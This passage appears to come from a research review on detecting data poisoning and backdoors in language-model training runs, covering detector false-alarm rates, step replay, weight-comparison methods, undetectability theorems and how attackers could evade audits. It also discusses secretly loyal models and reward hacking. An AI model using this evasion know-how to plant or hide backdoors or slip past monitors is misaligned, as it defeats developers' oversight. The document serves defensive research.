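| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

Some of these transitions may not be abrupt. A model with five states will tend to divide a run into stretches even if the weights change smoothly, and the later transitions are fairly evenly spaced. A detector based on these states would still fire at each transition.

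Regular timing could reduce false alarms because a developer would know when to expect them. The simplest approach is to ignore alarms within two standard deviations of each average time. This would silence the detector for about 11% of the run for the 160M model, about 25% for the 14M model, and 87% for the 410M model, so it would be almost useless at the largest size. An attacker who knows the timetable could also insert something while the detector is silenced. A better method would keep the detector on and flag changes that are unusually large for that step.

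The expected size of a change also varies during a run. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information from the activations and measured the angle between the classifiers' directions at consecutive checkpoints. The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000, and then fell to around 20° by the end. This pattern roughly followed the learning rate. A fixed threshold would therefore produce most of its false alarms early and might miss a late insertion.

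The two outliers were 410M runs that differed from the others only in their seeds. They had unusually low final accuracy on four tests and were the only runs in which van der Wal and colleagues observed loss spikes. The hidden Markov model identified the same two runs because their weights returned to earlier states. The runs left the usual sequence of states long before their test scores fell.

A developmental detector should find an unusual internal change followed by a change in behaviour. These two runs showed that pattern, although nobody had tampered with them. A detector that flagged only these two of the fifty runs would have a measured false-alarm rate of 4% per run, with a 95% upper bound of about 12%. At the 4% rate, if one run in 100 were tampered with, only about 20% of flagged runs would be tampered ones, even if the detector caught every tampered run.

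Outliers are also easier to recognise after training than during it. Van der Wal and colleagues adjusted the statistics by comparing ten seeds of the same model, which the developer of a single large run does not have. They needed at least the first 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps to predict its final accuracy reliably.

### Would a detector fire constantly?

In a 2023 comment on the post that proposed developmental interpretability, a reader argued that detecting and locating transitions would be of little use for alignment without understanding them, because the detectors would probably fire all the time.

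Murfet replied that it was too early to know how many transitions a large model goes through. He expected them to vary in scale and the largest to be the easiest to find, because they change how the whole network computes. He did not expect small transitions to overwhelm researchers, because these are hard to see without better tools and more computation. He also conceded that the programme could fail if the transitions that matter for alignment are all small.

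Simple rules applied to the loss at every step would fire dozens or hundreds of times in each *K2-Horizon* run. Most of those alarms probably have little to do with learning, so they don't show that models constantly undergo structural transitions. Coarser measurements flag changes much less often. The hidden Markov model usually detected four transitions in 143,000 steps, and Hoogland and colleagues identified four stage boundaries in their small language model.

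Murfet's reply holds only for coarse measurements like those. POLCA has since revealed many hidden breakthroughs in small clean models, and a search for backdoors would need similar sensitivity.

Large changes can also be hard to see in the loss. During later training of the 3.7B model in *K2-Horizon*, accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points on a general knowledge test and by 15 on a school mathematics test. The loss showed no corresponding spike, and both scores had recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint. A detector would have caught this change if it tracked test scores, but not if it tracked only the loss.

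His concession looks more important now than it did in 2023. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would probably have no detectable effect on the average loss or the LLC estimate of their largest model. Harmful fine-tuning data can have much larger effects, as Nghiem and colleagues showed with their trait directions. But for rare poison in pretraining, a detector with few enough false alarms to be usable would probably miss the poison, and one sensitive enough to find it would also flag much of the model's ordinary learning.

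## Comparison with a trusted reference instead of the previous checkpoint

A detector that compares each checkpoint with the previous one tests whether the model changed abruptly. Using a trusted reference instead lets the detector test whether the model changed differently from how it should have. The reference can be a clean run, a repeat of part of the same run, or the weight changes of models whose training the auditor knows.

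A detector that compares a run with a trusted reference can avoid flagging benign transitions that both runs share. For example, the loss of the largest *K2-Horizon* model jumped when its developers changed the data mix and reset the optimiser. A clean run with the same changes at the same step would show about the same jump, so the difference between the two loss curves would stay near zero.

This comparison works only if the suspect run and the reference go through transitions at about the same training steps. In the largest models that van der Wal and colleagues studied, the timing of some transitions varied by more than 20,000 steps between seeds, so a suspect run and a reference could differ for that long even if nobody had planted anything. The reference run therefore needs the same seed and data order as the suspect run, as in a matched clean run, or it has to restart regularly from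 the suspect run's checkpoints.

A full reference run doubles the compute. It also requires the training data, the code and someone who can vouch for both, whereas comparing successive checkpoints requires only the checkpoints. Researchers have tried to reduce these requirements by repeating small parts of a run or by training small sets of reference models.

### Repeating one training step

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, describe Proof-of-Training-Steps, a protocol for checking individual steps of a fine-tuning run:

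1. The developer and the auditor start with the same weights.
2. The developer trains for one step, then gives the auditor the new weights and a declaration of the batch, optimiser, random seed and other settings.
3. The auditor freezes the model's early layers and repeats the declared step, updating only the last layers.
4. The auditor measures the Euclidean distance between the two versions of the last layers and rejects the step if it exceeds a threshold.

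Freezing the early layers should not affect how the last layers change in a single step, because both sides calculate the gradient at the same starting weights. The auditor saves time because the gradient calculation works backwards from the output and can stop after a few layers. With Falcon3-1B, checking a step was about three times as fast as training on it.

This shortcut works less well over several steps. After the first step, the developer's early layers have changed but the auditor's have not, so even an honest developer's last layers drift away from the auditor's copy. Seddik and colleagues tested one to four steps and found that attacks became harder to detect as the number of steps grew.

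The protocol tolerates benign jumps in the loss because the auditor repeats the training on the declared data and so reproduces any jumps that data caused. To set the threshold, the auditor repeats honest training several times and takes a high quantile of the resulting distances. If the threshold is the 99th percentile, the auditor will reject about 1% of honest steps.

Seddik and colleagues report the distance for a dishonest developer divided by the distance for an honest one, so a value near 1 means the auditor cannot tell them apart. Their results show when poison increases the distance, but they do not report the false-rejection rate, which is how often an auditor would reject an honest step.

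### What repeating a step can catch

Seddik and colleagues tested the protocol on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The developer claimed to have used a clean batch but had poisoned some of the examples. The table covers a backdoor that made the models refuse ordinary requests when the prompt contained a trigger. It shows how often the backdoor worked on such prompts, and the share of poisoned examples at which the deception first became detectable in the output layer.

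| Poisoned share of the batch | Llama-3.2-1B | Falcon3-1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 56% | 43% | 16% | 25% |
| 25% | 88% | 70% | 69% | 84% |
| 50% | 82% | 73% | 82% | 89% |
| 75% | 89% | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| **Share at which the distance clearly rose** | 50% | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% |

In Llama, the backdoor already worked 88% of the time at a dose too low to detect from the output layer. Checking a few more layers made lower doses detectable in Llama too.

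Many of these models would have failed an ordinary behavioural test. With half the batch poisoned, Llama refused 59% of ordinary requests even without the trigger. A second backdoor, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, hardly depended on its trigger. With 75% of the batch poisoned, Llama complied with 59% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 57% when it was absent.

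The developer could also declare one step but secretly train for several more on poisoned data. After three hidden steps, the distance was more than three times as large as after a single poisoned step. The share of poison in the hidden batches made little difference, which suggests the check was mainly detecting the extra training.

Proof-of-Training-Steps compares the actual step only with the declared one, which is its main weakness for finding backdoors. A developer who doesn't know that the data contain poison will honestly declare the poisoned batch, and the auditor will repeat the step with the same poison and get the same weights. The protocol can therefore catch a dishonest employee or contractor, but not an outsider who planted documents on the web, because finding those documents would require inspecting the data.

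### Checking the record of a whole run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed earlier tests for a complete training record, which contains the data in order, the code and the checkpoints. One test uses the fact that a model briefly overfits to text it has just seen. For each example, the auditor calculates

memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on the example

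This value is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the example. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped much of the declared data, the peak is missing or weaker.

The test takes little compute because the auditor needs only a small sample. The full set of new tests requires about four loss calculations for every 100 training examples, and each calculation takes a third as much compute as a training update. The total is 4 × 0.01 × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the compute for the original run.

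Checking for memorization can't reveal data that the developer added secretly, because the auditor does not have those examples. To detect such data, Choi and colleagues look for training segments where the weights moved unusually far between checkpoints, then retrain the model over those segments. They tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Adding 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more text from the code-sharing site GitHub, made the weight change stand out. Retraining then confirmed that the declared data did not explain the change.

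Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address small additions and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. Each segment in their GPT-2 run contained about 490 million tokens. One poisoned document of the average length that Souly and colleagues used would make up 0.0003% of a segment, about 15,000 times smaller than the 5% addition.

Even so, it is useful to look for unusually large weight changes first and then retrain the flagged segments. Benign transitions can also cause large changes, but an auditor can clear a segment if retraining on the declared data reproduces the change. Auditors could use other developmental detectors in the same way, running one that needs little compute to choose which parts of a run to repeat. Choi and colleagues leave the choice of thresholds to future work, so they do not give a false-alarm rate for the combined procedure.

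### Exact replay and random checks

Rounding errors make small undeclared changes hard to detect, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and different processors often use different orders. Choi and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance when they compare weights, and Seddik and colleagues assume that the auditor has the same hardware as the developer.

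*OPEN-1B* (2026), a report from the company Gensyn, describes a training run that avoids this problem by fixing the order of the calculations. Anyone can repeat any step on a single ordinary machine and get bit-for-bit identical weights. The auditor needs no tolerance because an honest step always matches, and even one undeclared document should change some of the weights.

Exact replay could therefore catch a developer who secretly scattered poisoned documents through a large run. If 250 undeclared documents fell in 250 different steps, replaying a random 0.9% of all steps would have a 90% chance of including at least one of those 250. Replay would find nothing if the documents were part of the declared data.

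Deviations limited to a few steps are harder to find. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes audits of outsourced fine-tuning with planted deviations, such as a skipped update or a learning rate four times too high. If five steps in a 200-step run deviate, random checks must cover 74 steps to have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor could use the training log to choose suspicious steps, but a dishonest provider could falsify the log. When the researchers replaced the log entries for the deviating steps with smoothed values, the number of steps to check rose to 92. Both figures assume that replaying a deviating step always exposes it, so they are not measured detection rates.

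### Placing a weight change between two references

An auditor without the training data can compare the suspect model with models trained for known purposes. In TRACE, Bao and colleagues train reference models from the same base model, some to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them and some to do harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. Each model's update is its final weights minus the base model's weights. The average update of the models trained to comply is the harmful reference, μ_C. The non-harmful reference, μ_N, averages the updates of the refusal and harmless-task models, with the two groups contributing equally.

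TRACE then finds the mixture of the two references closest to the suspect model's update:

update ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

Neither γ_C nor γ_N can be negative. The harmful-objective coordinate is the harmful share of the mixture, γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N).

Suppose a model has two weights, and that the harmful reference is (4, 1) and the non-harmful one is (1, 4). An update of (3, 2) equals two thirds of the harmful reference plus one third of the non-harmful one, so its coordinate is 0.67. An update of (6, 4) has the same coordinate, because doubling the update doubles both amounts. This helps TRACE separate what a model learned from how far its weights moved.

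In the main experiment, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 8 billion weights on sets of 100 examples. For each base model, they trained ten models at each of 19 levels of the share of harmful examples, from 0% to 100%. The rank correlation between this share and the coordinate was between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order.

The coordinate separated the matched pairs of compliance and refusal models described earlier with an area under the ROC curve of 0.988, which showed that it was not just tracking the number of harmful prompts. Separation was weaker at the lowest dose, 1% harmful examples, where the area was 0.84 against matched refusal models and 0.72 against models trained only on harmless tasks. At 5%, both areas were above 0.99.

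The method also worked, without new reference models, on more realistic training sets of 10,000 examples from many sources. The harmful share of these sets ranged from 0% to 10%, and the rank correlations were 0.979 and 0.992 for the two base models tested. Bao and colleagues used up to 48 reference models for each base model, but 12 to 24 performed nearly as well.

### Why backdoored models scored lower than clean ones

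TRACE did much worse on backdoors. Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models to give toxic answers when an instruction contained a trigger. With half the examples poisoned, the backdoor worked on at least 99.7% of triggered prompts, while at most 0.5% of answers to ordinary prompts were toxic. Across poison rates from 1% to 50%, TRACE's area under the ROC curve was only 0.232.

An area under the ROC curve below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Here, a randomly chosen backdoored model scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only about 23% of the time. At poison rates of 25% and 50%, the area was 0.000, so every backdoored model scored lower than every clean model it was compared with, and an auditor who investigated the highest scores first would have started with the clean models.

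Reversing the score would raise the area to 0.768, but the detector would then treat harmful fine-tuning as safe. The auditor would also need examples of backdoored models to know that reversing it helps, and a different backdoor might shift the score the opposite way.

TRACE can miss a backdoor because it does not measure movement at right angles to both references. Suppose the model in the earlier example has a third weight that neither reference changes. If a backdoor moves that weight by 5, the update becomes (3, 2, 5), but its coordinate is still 0.67. TRACE can respond to a backdoor only through movement along the reference directions, and in this experiment that movement looked less harmful than clean training.

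To improve the result, Bao and colleagues added a third reference built from 24 backdoored models for each base model. This raised the area to 0.721, although it varied from 0.563 for OLMo to 0.990 for Qwen. With only eight backdoored models in the reference, the area was about 0.35. Adding the backdoor reference made TRACE slightly worse at finding harmful fine-tuning on unfamiliar data, lowering the area from nearly 1.00 to 0.95.

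The backdoored references used the same trigger and dataset as the test models, so the score of 0.721 measures how well TRACE recognises new copies of a known attack. A defender facing an unknown backdoor would not have such references. The test was also small, with five clean controls per base model. It counted models with 1% poison as backdoored, although the attack mostly failed at that level, so some of the apparent misses were models that the attack had failed to backdoor.

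### Using the base model as the reference

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use only the base model as a reference. They subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model and, for each of two matrices in every layer, keep the 20 directions that contribute most to the difference. As people use the model, a monitor records the normal range of cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, and flags any input whose similarity falls outside that range.

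In eight of nine backdoor set-ups, this method flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered prompts by the time the model finished its answer, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary inputs in every set-up. Zhong and Raghunathan think the 67% result came from two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary text and so widened the monitor's normal range.

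If normal inputs keep coming from the same distribution, the latest of *n* inputs has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the method's false-alarm rate per input is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit is about 2.6% after 100,000 inputs and 0.26% after a million.

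This monitor detects when someone uses a backdoor, not whether a model has one. Zhong and Raghunathan note that an audit cannot find a backdoor this way if none of the text contains the trigger. Bao and colleagues adapted the weight comparison to score whole models without running them, but the area under the ROC curve on their backdoors was 0.456, no better than chance. This is not a direct test of *Watch the Weights*, because they had to apply the comparison to different matrices than the original method used.

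Looking at the strongest directions also works best when the backdoor accounts for much of the fine-tuning. In the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the data. They warn that with a smaller share, the strongest directions would mostly reflect legitimate training. They also note that these comparisons show what fine-tuning changed, but are not enough to establish whether the change is a backdoor. For one of their backdoors, trained with an adapter, no method separated the backdoored model from its control.

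### False alarms under a different recipe

A reference can cause false alarms if its training recipe differs from the suspect model's. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares a suspect model with a clean fine-tuned reference, then measures how unusual the difference is relative to the differences between pairs of clean models. In one test, this method flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

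This is probably because ordinary fine-tuned models share much of their movement away from the base model. Suppose clean training usually moves the weights by 10 units in some direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Two clean models then typically differ by about 1.4 units. A clean model trained at a quarter of the learning rate might move only 2.5 units, putting it 7.5 units from the reference. It would look unusual because its weights changed too little, even though it has no hidden behavior.

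Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, but the test included only six clean models, so the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is still about 39%.

TRACE has a similar problem with thresholds. When Bao and colleagues changed the learning rate, the length of training or the adapter settings, the coordinate's absolute values shifted, but it still put models in almost the same order, with correlations of at least 0.993 between the old and new curves. An auditor could still rank models trained with the new settings, but a threshold chosen under the old ones might flag too many clean models or miss harmful ones.

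Even a different random seed can matter. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested activation clustering, a method for finding poisoned training images. The method divides the finished model's activations for each class of images into two clusters, and flags every image in the smaller cluster if that cluster contains at most 35% of the class.

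On clean CIFAR-10 data, the method flagged 1,731 of 50,000 images (3.46%) with one seed, 1,499 (3.00%) with another, and none with the other three. The false-alarm rate per image therefore averaged 1.3%, but two of the five runs had false alarms. On clean chest X-rays, the method raised no false alarms with any of the five seeds.

Tamang could not explain the difference between seeds, but it may come from how a single class split. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, and the largest cluster the method can flag contains 1,750. One class whose smaller cluster fell just below this limit could account for all 1,731 false alarms, while a slightly more even split would have produced none.

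The same limit may explain why clustering missed a successful attack. When Tamang poisoned 10% of the dataset, the backdoor worked 97% of the time, but clustering flagged no images with any seed. Half the images in the target class were poisoned, so the smaller cluster was probably too large to flag. Some clean runs therefore looked much more suspicious than the heavily poisoned ones.

A false-alarm rate measured under one recipe may not hold under another, and measuring it requires several seeds even for a single recipe. Replaying the suspect run's own steps avoids part of this problem because the reference uses the declared recipe. Unless the replay is exact, it still requires a new estimate of the rounding error whenever the hardware or software changes.

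### Which methods work during training

| Method | What the auditor needs | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Steps (Seddik and colleagues) | Weights before and after a step, the declared batch and settings, and matching hardware | During fine-tuning |
| Training-record checks (Choi and colleagues) | All the data, code and checkpoints, and hardware that can repeat parts of the run | After training |
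| TRACE (Bao and colleagues) | The base and suspect models, and at least 12 reference models | After fine-tuning, with some tests on earlier checkpoints |
| Trigger statistic (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*) | The base and suspect models, and about six clean fine-tuned models | After fine-tuning |
| Input monitoring (Zhong and Raghunathan) | The base and fine-tuned models, and ordinary inputs | After fine-tuning, while people use the model |
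| Activation clustering (Tamang) | The finished model and its training images | After training |

Proof-of-Training-Steps is the only one of these methods designed to stop an attack at the step where it begins. An auditor could apply some of the others to each checkpoint as it arrives, but few researchers have tested this. Bao and colleagues followed six training runs in which 5% of the examples were harmful. TRACE's coordinate and the models' compliance with harmful requests both rose overall during training, but they rose and fell together in only four runs. Bao and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold or measure how soon TRACE would have crossed it.

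Without rescaling, or references saved at the same stage of training, the trigger statistic could be especially prone to false alarms early in a run. A model that has just begun fine-tuning has moved only a short way from the base model, much like the clean models trained at a low learning rate.

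## From planted events to real ones

A developer who relies on a detector because it did well on planted events is making an inference with four premises:

1. The planted event works like the event the developer fears.
2. The detector responds to the event and not to the way experimenters planted it.
3. Nobody shaped the real event to avoid the detector.
4. The clean runs in the test resemble the runs the developer will monitor.

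The measured false-alarm rate will not carry over to real use if the clean runs are unrepresentative, and the measured hit rate will not carry over if any of the other premises is false.

### Sudden backdoors and gradual misbehaviour

Most planted backdoors act as soon as the trigger appears. For example, the model writes gibberish or stops refusing harmful requests when it reads a certain phrase. Researchers have pointed out since at least 2023 that real misbehaviour may develop gradually. A model that sought influence, for example, might build it up over many conversations without giving any single answer that a tester would mark as wrong.

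This objection is weaker than it first seems, because a developmental detector looks for when a model learns a behaviour, not when the model uses it. How fast a model learns a behaviour need not match how fast the behaviour acts. But experimenters confirm an insertion by counting bad outputs. If the misbehaviour shows only across hundreds of outputs, they will struggle to date its onset, and they need that date to score an alarm.

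The feared event may also have no trigger. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, describes a secretly loyal model, which always pursues a hidden goal such as advancing one person's interests. In January 2026 its author thought that ordinary behavioural tests could probably catch such a model, but that this might change as models got better at keeping secrets.

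Unwanted behaviour can develop gradually without an attacker too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After that model's launch, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers with creature words. The habit spread to answers without that personality, and some of the models' answers that mentioned goblins ended up in later fine-tuning data. OpenAI writes that the habit "crept in subtly", unlike bugs that appear as a spike in a training metric.

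Planted backdoors still resemble the feared events in an important way, because ordinary tests may never include the inputs that reveal either. Experimenters can also plant closer imitations of those events. For example, Hughes and colleagues trained some models to write negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up, with no added trigger phrase.

Harmless triggers remain a problem even when the event is realistic. Ordinary models respond to so many of them that Hughes and colleagues expect a search for arbitrary backdoors to produce many false positives. Developers can narrow the search without knowing any trigger by listing the behaviours they fear, much as Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits to track.

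### Signs of the event and signs of its insertion

A detector can score well by recognising the experimenters' training method. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show in *AuditBench* how much the method matters. They planted the same 14 hidden behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. They trained the model either on conversations that demonstrated a behaviour or on documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. An AI investigator tried to identify each behaviour with different sets of tools.

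With the weaker training against confession, tools that read or altered the model's activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but left it at about 34% on models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, tools that had helped on easier models often made the investigator less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues tested finished models, but a developmental detector's performance could depend on the insertion method in the same way. If researchers tested the detector only on models trained on documents, they could considerably overestimate how well it works.

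*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* points to one likely reason. When the researchers taught models false facts with 40,000 documents, adding 4,000 ordinary web documents substantially weakened the traces in the activations. With 40,000 web documents added, the automated investigator's average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for naming the broad topic. The paper attributes the traces to overfitting on data about a single subject. Poison in a real run would usually be mixed with much other text.

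Dilution may also weaken the event itself. Some of the models learned the false facts less well when the researchers added ordinary text, so some of the fading in the trace is what a good detector should find. Experimenters can separate the two effects by planting the same behaviour with several methods and dilutions, then comparing only the models in which it is equally strong. If the hit rate still varies widely, the detector is responding largely to the method.

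### Attackers who train against the detector

Experimenters who plant a backdoor usually don't try to hide it from the detector they are testing, but a real attacker might. The statistic in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* identified triggers in designs that the researchers created after fixing its rule. When they trained models to evade the statistic, it no longer identified any triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time. In all eight models from one type of evasion, however, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights. A revised statistic might use that evidence, but an attacker could train against the revision too.

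This kind of evasion requires control of the training procedure and knowledge of the detector. An outsider who plants documents on the web normally has neither, so the premise is much safer for outside poisoning than for a dishonest employee. Forethought suggests that companies might keep some details of their audits private. It also proposes a way to test how much the audits depend on secrecy. Defenders freeze their methods while attackers with steadily greater access try to beat them. That access includes more poison at any point in training, repeated attempts against the frozen methods, and eventually the model's weights midway through the run. Once an attack succeeds, the attackers freeze it and the defenders try to improve. A detector's hit rate at each level of access would be more informative than a single rate for attackers who were not trying to hide.

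### What the undetectability theorems cover

Cryptography limits what any auditor can detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two main results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In both, a dishonest trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to change the model's answer by slightly altering the input.

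The more general result applies to any training procedure, but assumes that the auditor can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. No such auditor with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes, as does most of modern cryptography, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

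The other result holds even if the auditor can read every weight and all the training data, but it covers only simple networks with one hidden layer of random, fixed weights. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For another, it assumes that a faint pattern is hard to find in random data. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept, because developers normally train the weights they first set at random.

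*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended full-access undetectability to a class of deeper networks. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing at telling backdoored models from clean ones. But the first layer has to be random and fixed, and developers of standard language models train theirs. The paper also describes work from 2024 that covered some language models with methods that are far from practical.

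An auditor who watches training would see nothing unusual in the full-access cases. The dishonest trainer uses the honest data and training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers that set the fixed weights. The source of the backdoor is present from the first checkpoint, so a developmental detector has no data onset to find.

To prevent these attacks, the auditor could instead supply the random numbers, or have several parties generate them together, and then verify that the trainer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that proving the computation honest would take considerably more work than the training itself. They warn that such a proof would help mainly when the trainer provides only computing power, and that the problem is much harder when the trainer also designs the training.

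The theorems do not settle whether an auditor can detect a backdoor that a language model learns from poisoned data. The model acquires such a backdoor through weight updates, and the auditor can compare checkpoints from before and after. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectability, because statistical defences had already found traces of it. This is some reason for optimism, but it does not show that a detector can find a few hundred poisoned documents among billions.

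### Test runs and frontier runs

The runs in published tests are much smaller than current frontier runs and usually cover only one stage of training. The most detailed public training recipes for large models are for open models, such as those described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company estimated that its best model was three to six months behind the leading closed models.

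| Work | Largest model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| LLC estimates (Hoogland and colleagues) | 3 million weights | Clean pretraining |
| POLCA (Kangaslahti and colleagues) | 40 million weights | Clean pretraining |
| Planted backdoors, with no detector (Souly and colleagues) | 13 billion weights | Pretraining on 260 billion tokens |
| Changes of objective (Rao and colleagues) | 14 billion weights | Fine-tuning of adapters |
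| Trait directions (Nghiem and colleagues) | 14 billion weights | Fine-tuning |
| *K2-Horizon* | 375 billion weights | Pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens, then several more stages |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 1.6 trillion weights | Pretraining on 33 trillion tokens, then several more stages |

The largest DeepSeek model has about 120 times as many weights as the largest model Souly and colleagues poisoned, and it trained on nearly 130 times as many tokens. The ratio of weights somewhat overstates the gap, because the DeepSeek model uses only 49 billion weights for each token. It has more than 500,000 times as many weights as the language model in the LLC study.

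The later stages differ even more from the tests. After pretraining, the largest *K2-Horizon* model went through four stages of mid-training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text. The developers then made five copies and specialised each with reinforcement learning, for example in search or scientific reasoning. They merged the copies' weights within minutes and fine-tuned the result. The merge alone could set off a detector that compares successive checkpoints, because the weights change without any training.

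DeepSeek also trained separate specialists, but combined them by having one student model learn from its own answers under their guidance. Fu and colleagues saw backdoors emerge suddenly in this kind of distillation. A detector developed on ordinary fine-tuning might respond very differently to this distillation, even when every specialist is clean.

Researchers have rarely tested developmental detectors on reinforcement learning in language models. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) offers an early result on reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn reward. It compares the main direction of the weight updates at two checkpoints. In a clean run, the similarity was about 0.8 in nearly all parts of the model, and in a run with reward hacking it was about 0.2 lower. The difference is promising, but so few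 runs provide very little evidence about false alarms.

Matched controls are also harder to build for reinforcement learning. The model trains on its own answers, so once a planted change alters a few of them, the suspect run and the clean run no longer train on the same data. A detector could respond to this growing difference even when the planted change is harmless.

Tests on smaller models still have some value because some features of training, such as the behavioural phases that Michaelov and colleagues found, are similar across model sizes. The K2 team has also released 380 checkpoints covering every stage of its six models, so researchers can check detectors for false alarms on a modern training recipe. But six runs are far too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, and even small changes to the recipe can cause false alarms, as a lower learning rate alone did in one backdoor detector.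 Comparable clean runs are easiest to obtain in fine-tuning, where they take little compute.

### Why failure counts for more than success

Planted events may be easier to detect than real ones, but testing on them can still rule out bad detectors. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. They tried three methods that used gradients to search for effective prompts, and none ever found a planted trigger. This is a good reason not to rely on those methods against a careful attacker.

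A good result is weaker evidence, as their successful method shows. They added about 24,000 random tokens to prompts, one at a time, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. This recovered the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. A real defender could find a single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but could not list every possible phrase or style of writing.

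A rough calculation shows that failing an easier test can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose a developer initially gives a detector a 20% chance of working on real events. A detector that works on them has a 95% chance of passing the easier test, while one that doesn't still has a 50% chance, perhaps because it responds to the side effects of a low-effort insertion. Passing raises the developer's estimate from 20% to 32%, whereas failing lowers it to about 2%. These figures are illustrative, but better controls would make passing more informative by making it harder for a useless detector to pass.

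The argument from failure works only if the planted event is easier for that detector. A backdoor that stays hidden on ordinary text may be harder to detect from activations than a secret loyalty that affects every answer, so a detector that missed the backdoor could still catch the loyalty. TRACE separated models with harmful objectives very well but ranked backdoored models below clean ones. A failure therefore supports conclusions only about events that are at least as hard to detect from the same signal.

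### An imagined slow drift

Suppose a model's objective shifts steadily over 100 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, a detector measures the change since the previous one and fires if it is more than three standard deviations above normal. The drift raises each measurement by only 0.2 standard deviations.

If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, the detector will fire at least once in about 23% of drifting runs and about 13% of clean runs over the same stretch. If researchers count any alarm during the drift as a hit, they will report a 23% hit rate, even though they would expect over half of those hits from chance alone.

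The drift is much easier to see in the total change. Over 100 checkpoints, the shift adds up to 20 standard deviations of a single measurement, while random noise in the total grows to only 10. At a 13% false-alarm rate, a single comparison between the start and the end would catch about 80% of drifting runs. Real models also drift for ordinary reasons, so researchers would need matched clean runs to know how much total change to expect.

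A test that contains only abrupt events would not show how poorly the detector catches slow ones. Suppose it catches 90% of abrupt events and about 22% of slow events, and half of all real events are slow. It would score 90% in the test but catch about 56% of events in use.

Even the comparison with the start of the run could miss a drift like the goblin habit in OpenAI's models. That habit grew over several models, and some later fine-tuning data already contained it. If the starting model has part of the habit, the change within one run will understate how far the behaviour has moved.

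### An imagined backdoor at a scheduled data change

Suppose experimenters plant a backdoor at the same step where they switch to a new mix of ordinary data, and the detector responds strongly to the switch but not at all to the backdoor. The detector's score then depends entirely on the control runs and the scoring rule.

| Control runs and scoring rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate per run |
|---|---|---|
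| Clean runs without a data change | 100% | 0% |
| Clean runs with the same data change | 100% | 100% |
| The same clean runs, ignoring alarms at scheduled changes | 0% | 0% |

The detector behaves the same way in all three cases but looks perfect in the first. Rao and colleagues' experiment carries a similar risk, because each change of objective coincided with the start of a new fine-tuning round.

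Ignoring alarms at scheduled changes avoids the false alarms but leaves gaps that an attacker could exploit. The largest *K2-Horizon* model had at least eight such changes: a new data mix in pretraining, the starts of four mid-training stages, the start of reinforcement learning, the merge and the final fine-tuning.

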